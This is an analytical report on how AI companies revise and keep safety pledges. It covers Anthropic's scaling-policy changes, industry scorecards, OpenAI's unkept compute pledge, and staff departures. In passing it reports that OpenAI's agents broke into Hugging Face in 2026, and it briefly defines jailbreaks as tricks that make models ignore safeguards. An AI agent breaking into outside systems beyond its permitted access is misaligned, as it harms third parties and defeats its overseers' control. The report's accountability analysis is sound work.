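| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped in 3.0; some delays remain, depending on competitors | Removed | Possibly within two years, on Anthropic's own expectations |
| Define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped in 2.1 | Removed | About two months later |
| Test every three months | Every six months from 2.0 | Weakened | Already in force |
| Secure ASL-3 models against insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded in 2.2 | Weakened | Later the same month |
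| Keep ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Kept in 3.0 | Unchanged | Already in force |
| Publish an overall assessment of risk | Introduced in 3.0 | New | At once |
| Submit Risk Reports to outside review | The Trust can demand it from 3.2 | Strengthened | At once |
| Show staff the unredacted Risk Report | From all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people in 3.4 | Weakened | Already in force |

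### The case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the company argues, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether this is right depends on how competitors respond. Suppose three companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 6. One pauses, removing its 2 points, and the other two take its customers and speed up. If each of them now adds 2.5 points, the total falls to 5 and the pause has helped. If each adds 3.5, the total rises to 7 and the pause has made things worse. Anthropic gives no such estimate in the policy and acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

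Anthropic (2026) also describes two disappointments in its announcement of version 3.0. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in. Meanwhile, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

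Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more personal account in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and that it was mainly a response to design flaws. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, so he has a financial interest in the company.

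He thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but possible. Preventing people from tricking Claude into helping with weapons took the cooperation of many departments, and he doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without something like the RSP. But leadership thought models might well reach the higher levels within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the security they required by then without pausing for years or slowing down almost as much. So staff either tried approaches that were unlikely to work or made small improvements and hoped the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

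He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, because admitting to them would have forced Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think the company decided unreasonably. But this pressure is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, since the more burdensome the consequence, the stronger the company's motive to conclude that the condition hasn't been met. One solution is to remove the consequence. Another, which would have kept the promise, is to let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has moved some way toward outside review, but reviewers comment on its reports and the company still makes the decision.

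### Was all this foreseeable in 2023?

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had presented it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it should never have published, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked someone for doubting that the pause conditions were clear, replying that they were in bold type on the second page. Hubinger has since said that he was only claiming that the policy drew clear lines, and that Anthropic could still move them.

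A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called it "completely obvious from day one" that incentives would force Anthropic to give up such promises. People often say this in hindsight, but here there is evidence that people considered these pressures at the time. The footnote in version 1.0 shows that Anthropic had thought about competitors' dangerous models in 2023 and declined to treat them as an excuse. METR's introduction to such policies, from the same year, recommended an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead. Karnofsky says he already doubted then that a company could protect its models from state hackers if powerful AI came soon. He supported the ambitious version anyway, because he expected companies to push back on whatever they couldn't do and thought people would eventually "figure something out".

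Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that prospects for strong regulation were near their peak in 2023. He concedes that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

Each side is right about part of Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0. In 2023 it was hard to know that tests would leave a model's danger so uncertain for so long, and Anthropic learned this by running them. But its main argument is pressure from competitors, which draws least on experience because Anthropic had already considered such pressure and written that it wouldn't be an excuse.

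### Telling learning from retreat

The share of changes that loosen the rules is only weak evidence that a company is retreating from its commitments. Suppose a company that is honestly learning loosens its rules in 60% of its changes, because first drafts tend to be too rigid, while a retreating company does so in 90%. If eight out of ten changes loosen the rules, that result is only about 1.6 times as likely from the retreating company. An observer who began with even odds should now think there is about a 62% chance that the company is retreating.

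The reason for a change is better evidence of whether a commitment is durable. If a company changes its policy because of a lesson, the lesson should come from trying to comply, as when Anthropic found that testing every three months made the tests worse. The replacement should also serve the same purpose. Testing every six months still catches dangerous models, though later. The Roadmap and the Risk Reports may improve Anthropic's safety work and give the public more information about it, but neither stops the company from training a model it can't make safe.

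The timing of version 3.0 is harder to interpret than that of the 2025 changes. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before any model had clearly required a pause. Mowshowitz counts this in its favour, because admitting the change early is more honest than changing the rule just before a release. But Anthropic acted because it could see the obligation coming. Karnofsky thought the last possible moment to make the change might come fairly soon, and that waiting until then would look worse.

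Anthropic's future behaviour will be the best evidence of which explanation is right. If the old consequences were distorting its judgement, it should now find it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold or that the overall risk is high. If it was retreating, it should keep raising its thresholds as models approach them and quietly soften the Roadmap goals it misses. Anthropic has revised its AI research threshold twice since February, which is a sign of retreat, but a weak one because it published and explained the changes.

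Karnofsky says he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for a unilateral pause. Anthropic could give a dated copy of such a document to the Trust, which could later say whether those circumstances had arisen and what the company did. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long pause that requires a real sacrifice.

### OpenAI and Google

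Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 revision, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Anthropic chose a similar structure a year later, making its safeguards depend on what competitors do.

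OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions narrow the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Within about six months, starting with Anthropic's October 2024 revision, all three companies had stated in their policies that a competitor's weaker safeguards could justify lowering their own standards.

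One company's use of its clause can also trigger another's. If two companies can't see each other's safeguards, a rumour may be enough for both to invoke the exception.

OpenAI announced a further revision after its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A revision that follows an incident is a good test of the method, because the company has just learned something and has an urgent reason to get back to work. An outsider should check whether the new text would require more of the models involved than the old text did.

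In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. The revised principles refer instead to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which leaves Google free to judge each project itself.

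The pledge had no threshold or test that could turn out to be badly designed, so Google is unlikely to have found it unworkable. The company instead cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead. Competitors including OpenAI and Anthropic had announced defence partnerships in the preceding months, which made the pledge harder to keep. It had lasted more than six years, and an observer in 2023 might reasonably have called it durable.

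The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, has also found that companies weakened their commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to drop their own promises to pause, without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. They viewed version 3.0 negatively at first but came to view it mildly favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

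### When practice and text differ

Comparing versions of a policy shows what a company's own rules still require, but the company may do more or less than that. Anthropic has sometimes done more. It turned on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having shown that its model was dangerous enough to need them. It also began trial outside reviews of its Risk Reports before the policy required any, and later went even further beyond the policy in the access it gave METR's evaluators.

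A policy can also weaken in practice before its text changes. Mowshowitz thinks that by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it was mostly deciding whether its own arguments for safety seemed reasonable, even though the pause commitment was still in the text. If so, dropping the commitment in February was a smaller change than it seemed from the headlines, and outsiders had been overestimating the policy for some time. He has more hope for stands a company takes now, such as Anthropic's in its dispute with the Pentagon that same month, than for promises to take one later.

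Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the new policy forces Anthropic to write good Risk Reports. He expects the pressure to come from people comparing the reports that companies publish. Anthropic now addresses legal requirements, such as California's rule that companies follow the frameworks they publish, in separate documents, so the RSP is no longer the only one to check. A promise that has disappeared from the RSP may survive there in a form that a regulator can enforce.

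## What public scorecards of AI companies measure

Comparing policies line by line is slow and covers only what companies have written. Several groups have also tried to judge what companies do, by turning promises into a checklist or a set of grades. Scores are easy to quote, so it matters what a company has to do to earn one.

### Eight promises, thirty points

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the fifteen companies that accepted the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. Because the commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, the paper uses excerpts from their text to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The red-teaming commitment, for example, becomes three: whether a company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do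 so, and whether the exercises cover every risk the commitment lists.

A company earned a point if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports and policies available by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues. Two people scoring by coin toss would have agreed about half the time, so the wording of the commitments evidently left a lot to judgement.

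The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, one indicator behind OpenAI. That gap means very little, since the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference seems to come from how they scored Palantir, which they didn't regard as a frontier developer. The average is 17% if Palantir gets a zero and 22.9% if it gets full marks because the commitment doesn't apply to it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Palantir under the first method.

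Companies that made no models that produce sound or pictures also got full marks by default on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. This helped raise the average for this commitment to 92.2%. Cohere earned 4 of its 13 points this way, and would have scored 35% instead of 43% if the researchers had left those indicators out.

### How a company earns or misses a point

One of the indicators on model weights is whether a company limits access to "those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company must have published evidence that it restricts access to the weights, not just to data or code.

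OpenAI earned the point by describing an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Inflection missed it because it described restrictions only on data and code. Cohere said that only authorised employees who needed cloud infrastructure could use it, but did not mention weights. Anthropic's safety policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they limited access to the weights. Meta stated an intention but gave no evidence that it had acted on it. Adobe had published nothing relevant.

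Five companies therefore scored zero for quite different reasons. Anthropic may well have protected its weights better than some companies that earned the point, and one more sentence in its policy might have changed its score. The researchers had only the companies' documents, so they couldn't have checked this. Their strictness was reasonable, because otherwise a general statement about good security would have earned the point. But the indicator measures whether a company has published a certain kind of statement, and that is only loosely related to how hard its weights are to steal.

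### Did early signatories do better?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

Another explanation is that the early group contained most of the largest AI developers. Six of its seven members belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and those six had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the late group's average. Forum membership also directly earned a company two points, because the researchers counted it as evidence of sharing information about risks. The result is therefore weak evidence that signing early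 indicates sincerity, and that pattern didn't hold for the Business Roundtable statement.

The companies also didn't all sign the same text. The July version covered models more powerful than the industry's current best, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company with a mediocre model that signed the September version could therefore have had more to do than under the July version.

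Nobody has scored non-signatories on the same 30 indicators, so the study can't compare them with signatories, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. The study recommends that signatories report what they changed because of their commitments, which would help if the companies could be trusted to report it accurately.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers a broader range of conduct. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news articles and a survey of the companies, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones.

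The table gives the overall results alongside the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July. A score of 3.0 is a B and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C |
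| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The grades were lowest, with none above a D+, for what the institute calls existential safety, meaning companies' plans for keeping advanced AI under control.

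The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving goalposts", and the institute told Anthropic to restore its commitment. The institute also found that all four companies had gradually reversed their bans on military work.

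Yet Anthropic's score rose slightly, from 2.64 to 2.66, in the year it dropped that commitment. The reviewers clearly noticed the change, but it was a small part of what they were grading. If all 37 indicators had equal weight, falling from an A to an F on one would lower a company's overall score by only about 0.11. A company can easily make up for that by publishing more about its models. The other three companies that had weakened their pledges also scored higher than a year earlier, although OpenAI's grade had fallen since the December 2025 edition.

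Five of the nine companies completed the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published a safety framework, which was one of the institute's complaints.

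Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel sceptical of those risks might have graded more generously. Outsiders can't work out how much difference that would make, because the individual grades and weights are confidential. Wang and colleagues published a reason for each of their 480 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total.

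Both scorecards put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on top. But both rely largely on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well on each.

SaferAI, another organisation that rates AI companies, assesses how they manage risk and what their safety frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* featured SaferAI's ratings in 2025 alongside the institute's own. Grading frameworks is useful because a precise rule makes a later breach easier to prove. The Future of Life Institute criticises some frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, properly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. But a company can easily add a number to a document and remove it a year later. Anthropic's 2023 policy would probably have received a good grade for its explicit promise to pause.

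### Companies' own reports on elections

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed the AI Elections Accord. Their eight commitments included detecting and responding to deceptive AI-generated election content and being open about their policies. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, examines what the companies later said they had done. It covers three opportunities they had to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the center in December.

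About 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half responded on each of the other two occasions. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. That average includes every commitment they said something about, so it isn't a compliance rate. The platform X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without describing what they did. Google gave more detail, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund.

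The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without verifying them. It marked each commitment as met, partly met, or "failure to report/no progress". Unlike Wang and colleagues, it also used a "not applicable" mark. Arm, which designs processors, got that mark on commitments about deceptive content instead of automatic points.

Responses may have dropped after May because companies lost interest once the headlines had passed, or because a research institute's request is easier to ignore than a letter from the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The figures don't show which. The center's final ratings don't help, because it gave each company its best result from the three occasions, so a company that reported fully in May and then went silent would keep its May mark.

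### What a zero can mean

All these assessments penalise companies in some way for not disclosing what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem, because companies never promised to publish what they were doing, except under the commitment on public reporting, and describing security in detail can weaken it. But they point out that at least one company met each indicator on model weights, and conclude that the others could probably disclose more without harm.

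A company's silence about a safety commitment is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise usually say so. In an invented example, 70% of companies restrict access to their model weights, but only 30% of those publish the fact. If no company falsely claims a safeguard, a company that is silent about restrictions still has about a 62% chance of having them. If 70% also offer rewards for finding flaws, and 95% of those publicise them because an unknown reward attracts no reports, a company that is silent about rewards has only about a 10% chance of offering any. The researchers' checklist would give both companies a zero.

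A company that reports on something and then stops, as with the vanished emissions targets, deserves more suspicion than one that never mentioned it.

A company can also report many tests and earn no credit for them. Salesforce said it had conducted 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it earned no point because it hadn't shown that they covered the required kinds of risk. Readers can't tell from the score whether the tests were narrow or were thorough but badly described.

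### What a point can mean

Points are no easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, partly because it had extended its programme to cover its models. But in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the programme before the end of 2024, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have defined problems with a model differently. Either way, someone who sees only the full marks won't know about the dispute.

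Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the promise is so vague that a programme excluding many model flaws "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Paying for reports of jailbreaks might bring in many more claims and much more work for engineers. A company that avoids this by excluding jailbreaks can still earn a point for having a programme.

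The indicator for outside red-teaming has the same weakness. OpenAI earned a point for a standing network of experts who help assess its models, and Cohere and Stability AI each earned one for taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Maintaining a network is an installment cost, but a company can take part in one event and never do it again.

Some points don't help distinguish between companies. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which is also how they advertise them, and all sixteen earned a point for joining a government consortium on AI safety.

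The researchers also credited companies for good practices even when other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues mention this conflict and question whether such broad commitments mean anything.

Press reports can reveal conduct that a company would not publish. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but they were scoring a later model, o1, and excluded press reports from all their scores. Their rule is fair in that every company controls the evidence about itself, but it also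 lets a company leave out whatever makes it look bad. The Future of Life Institute uses news articles, and it found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

### Scoring the same things again

A score from one date can't show whether a practice will last. Scores from two dates are better, but only if the scorers track individual points. Suppose two companies each earn 18 of 30 points in both 2025 and 2026. One earns the same 18 points both times, while the other stops doing six things and starts doing six others. The first company has kept all of its earlier practices, and the second only two-thirds of them. The share of earlier points that a company still holds is therefore a better measure of durability than the total.

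The standards have to stay fixed as well. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed often enough that a new scorer assessing an unchanged company would probably answer about seven of the 30 indicators differently. That could look like a serious retreat or a great improvement in the company's conduct. To avoid this, new scorers could score the old evidence again along with the new. They would need saved copies of the old documents, since companies often remove pages from their websites.

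The Future of Life Institute's repeated scorecards come closest to this, but they aren't a fixed test. The institute has added companies, and its reviewers choose their own weights. The rise in Anthropic's score from 2.64 to 2.66 therefore can't show whether the company kept the practices that earned its earlier grade.

Fixed indicators can go out of date, and companies can learn to satisfy them without doing anything useful. A sensible compromise would be to keep a core of old indicators and report new ones separately. If a company gives up a practice, the scorers should record why and what replaced it. They should also record what keeping each practice would have required of the company since the last round.

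Independent checks would make each round more informative. The Brennan Center proposes that companies signing future election accords pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. An auditor could find out whether Salesforce's 19 exercises were thorough or whether Anthropic restricted access to its weights, which can't be determined from the companies' websites.

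## What money, computing power, staff and inside observers reveal

Much of what a company gives up for safety appears in budgets, staff lists and messages between managers, not on its website. Outsiders rarely see these records, but they occasionally learn what is in them from a leak, a resignation or, since the autumn of 2026, an evaluator working inside the company.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such systems could lead to human extinction, and it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling them.

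This looked like a serious sacrifice, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to train and run its products. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's leaders set computing budgets every quarter and gave Superalignment far less than a fifth. Researchers could ask for extra capacity for new projects between budgets, but the leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, though one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

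Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, while another said it had been there from the start. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. The commitment seems to have depended on one senior supporter, who lost his position within five months.

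In May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving. Leike resigned two days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company.

OpenAI described this differently, saying it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep improving with each new model. They put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about controlling future ones. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the 20%.

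### Did OpenAI break the promise?

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike complained of a shortage under his own name. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the shortage was real.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI promised the computing power for work on a problem to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so work outside Superalignment could count. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule.

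This defence isn't persuasive, because a company that planned to deliver late would hardly have turned down small requests from the team it called its "chief basic research bet" and then dissolved that team. But the wording leaves outsiders unable to prove a breach. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has since used on this problem.

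### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which fixed the amount at its July 2023 level. Some news reports made the pledge sound bigger. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI would devote 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", and Transformer called it 20% of the company's total. Readers of these reports and OpenAI's own staff could have expected the team's computing power to grow with the company.

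Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power that month and promised 20. If it has 1,000 units four years later, those 20 units are only 2% of the total. In general, a promised share *s* shrinks to *s*/*g* when the total grows by a factor of *g*. If the total triples every year, 20% becomes 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. If OpenAI meant 20 units spread evenly over the four years, it promised 5 units a year, which is 0.5% of the total after tenfold growth.

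A promise of a fixed amount of computing power can be made in good faith. Twenty units let researchers run the same experiments however many chips the rest of the company has. But the promise gets easier to keep as the company grows, so it was hardest to keep at the start. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI failed to keep it during that early period.

A company could avoid the problem by promising the larger of a fixed amount and a share of its current total. For example, with a minimum of 20 units and a share of 5%, the team would get 20 units until the company had 400, and 5% of the total after that. Outsiders would also need to know the starting total, which work counts and who checks the figures.

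### A billion dollars for evaluation

The plan that Anthropic and Accenture announced in September 2026 has a similar problem. Tom's Guide described it as at least $1 billion from each company for AI safety. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a narrower plan, in which the two companies "expect to invest" the money in "building capacity in this area", meaning independent evaluation of frontier AI.

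Spread evenly over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year. Whether that is a lot for Anthropic depends on what it is compared with. The table shows Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, doubled to approximate a full year. The Indian Express (2026) took the half-year figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale.

| Anthropic's annualised figure | Amount | $200 million as a share of it |
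|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure expense | $17.9 billion | 1.1% |
| Revenue | $32.6 billion | 0.6% |
| Operating loss | $1.4 billion | 14% |

None of these percentages measures Anthropic's total safety spending as a share of its budget. The $200 million excludes Anthropic's own safety researchers, the computing power they use and its product safeguards. The computing expense covers both training models and answering customers' questions, but excludes most salaries. It grew from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If it doubled every year while spending on evaluation stayed at $200 million, the 1.1% would fall below 0.3% in two years.

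The two companies' plans total $2 billion, but that figure may overstate what they are sacrificing. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, so some of Anthropic's $1 billion may become Accenture's income. Accenture will also evaluate other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so its own $1 billion may be an ordinary investment in a growing market.

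The plan at least has an amount and a period. If Anthropic spends at an even pace, it will have spent $200 million by September 2027, and outsiders can ask then whether it has done so.

### Moving people

Anthropic also reportedly reassigned roughly 150 engineers to safety-related work in August 2026. Reassigning engineers is often better evidence of commitment than announcing plans to hire more, because another part of the company loses them immediately.

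The cost of reassigning engineers depends mainly on how long they are away from their old teams. If an engineer costs $1 million a year (an invented figure), moving 150 of them for three months costs about $38 million, and moving them permanently costs $150 million a year. The product teams also lose whatever those engineers would have built, unless the company quickly hires replacements. An outsider would want to know which teams lost people, what the engineers now do and when they go back.

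Companies can also move staff away from safety work, or reassign them so often that outsiders can't count them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes two leadership changes that OpenAI did not publicly announce on its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks. OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role the following year to become an intern on a healthcare team.

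An OpenAI spokesperson said that one committee, whose leadership rotates every year, now oversaw this area, and that several teams shared the work. This may work well, because a safety specialist who sits with the engineers may notice problems sooner, but it makes safety staffing harder for outsiders to check. If a company has a 25-person safety team, an outsider can ask a year later whether it still has 25 people. Once those people are spread across ten teams and have other duties, only the company can say how much safety work they do, and even the company may not know.

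### What counts as safety spending?

A separate figure for safety spending in each company's accounts would help. The Indian Express's summary of Anthropic's prospectus gives one total for computing and infrastructure and no separate amount for safety. To publish such a figure, a company would have to decide how to count safety work that also improves its products.

In 2023 OpenAI said that Superalignment was in addition to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. The testing that Altman and Brockman emphasised a year later is much closer to product development, because a company needs to know whether its next model works. So OpenAI could have spent more on safety overall after May 2024 while spending less on the problem it had promised the 20% for.

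Cost-bearing includes only the money a company would not have spent for profit alone. Suppose a company spends $100 million on software that monitors its coding agents, but would have spent $70 million of that anyway to meet its customers' demands. All $100 million may reduce risk, but only the remaining $30 million is evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety.

Nobody can know the $70 million exactly, although competitors' spending gives a rough idea. A more practical option is for a company to publish two totals, a broad one covering everything that plausibly reduces risk and a narrow one covering only work with little commercial use, such as research on controlling systems not yet built. If the broad total rose every year while the narrow one shrank, the company's commitment to safety would be following its commercial interests. A company could still manipulate both figures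 by relabelling projects, so an auditor would have to check the labels.

### What departing employees can tell

Nearly everything the public knows about the 20% pledge came from people who worked on it or close to it. Employees see the refused requests and know whether a test ended because it was finished or because the launch date arrived.

Some of their testimony is much more useful than the rest. Leike's remark about struggling for compute is specific enough for someone with the records to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said that he had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders, which is mainly evidence about his own judgement. But he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. This shows that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

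Several people making the same complaint may not be independent evidence, because colleagues discuss their grievances and come to share a view. Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that William Saunders, also of the Superalignment team, complained that OpenAI put "newer, shinier products" first, which is almost Leike's phrase. Agreement between people from different departments should count for more.

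Staff who speak out are also not typical. Employees who are happy with a company's safety work tend to stay and have little reason to talk about it. Transformer counted eight people concerned about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, but The Information had reported that OpenAI fired two of them for allegedly leaking. The count also leaves out anyone with similar concerns who stayed because they thought the company was doing well.

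Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn describes exit agreements that let the company take back equity they had already earned if they criticised it in public. The agreements also barred them from acknowledging that the clause existed, and OpenAI told staff that anyone who refused to sign would lose the equity too. After the news site Vox reported on the terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never used it and was changing its paperwork. The provision could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never used it, since few employees would risk most of their savings.

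Such agreements make former employees' silence very weak evidence that a company keeps its promises. Suppose an employee who is free to speak has a 60% chance of complaining publicly after leaving a company that neglects its promises, and a 10% chance after leaving one that keeps them. If five people leave, all five are about 58 times as likely to stay silent at the company that keeps its promises. If a gag clause lowers the chances of complaining to 10% and 2%, they are only about 1.5 times as likely to. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the influence real leavers have on each other, but the difference is large enough that outsiders should find out the exit terms before treating silence as reassuring.

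Staff who stay can also speak up, if they think it is safe. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, said in 2026 that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of employees at the leading companies. The rest may have disagreed with the petition or been afraid to sign it.

### Three dismissals

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of the three had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

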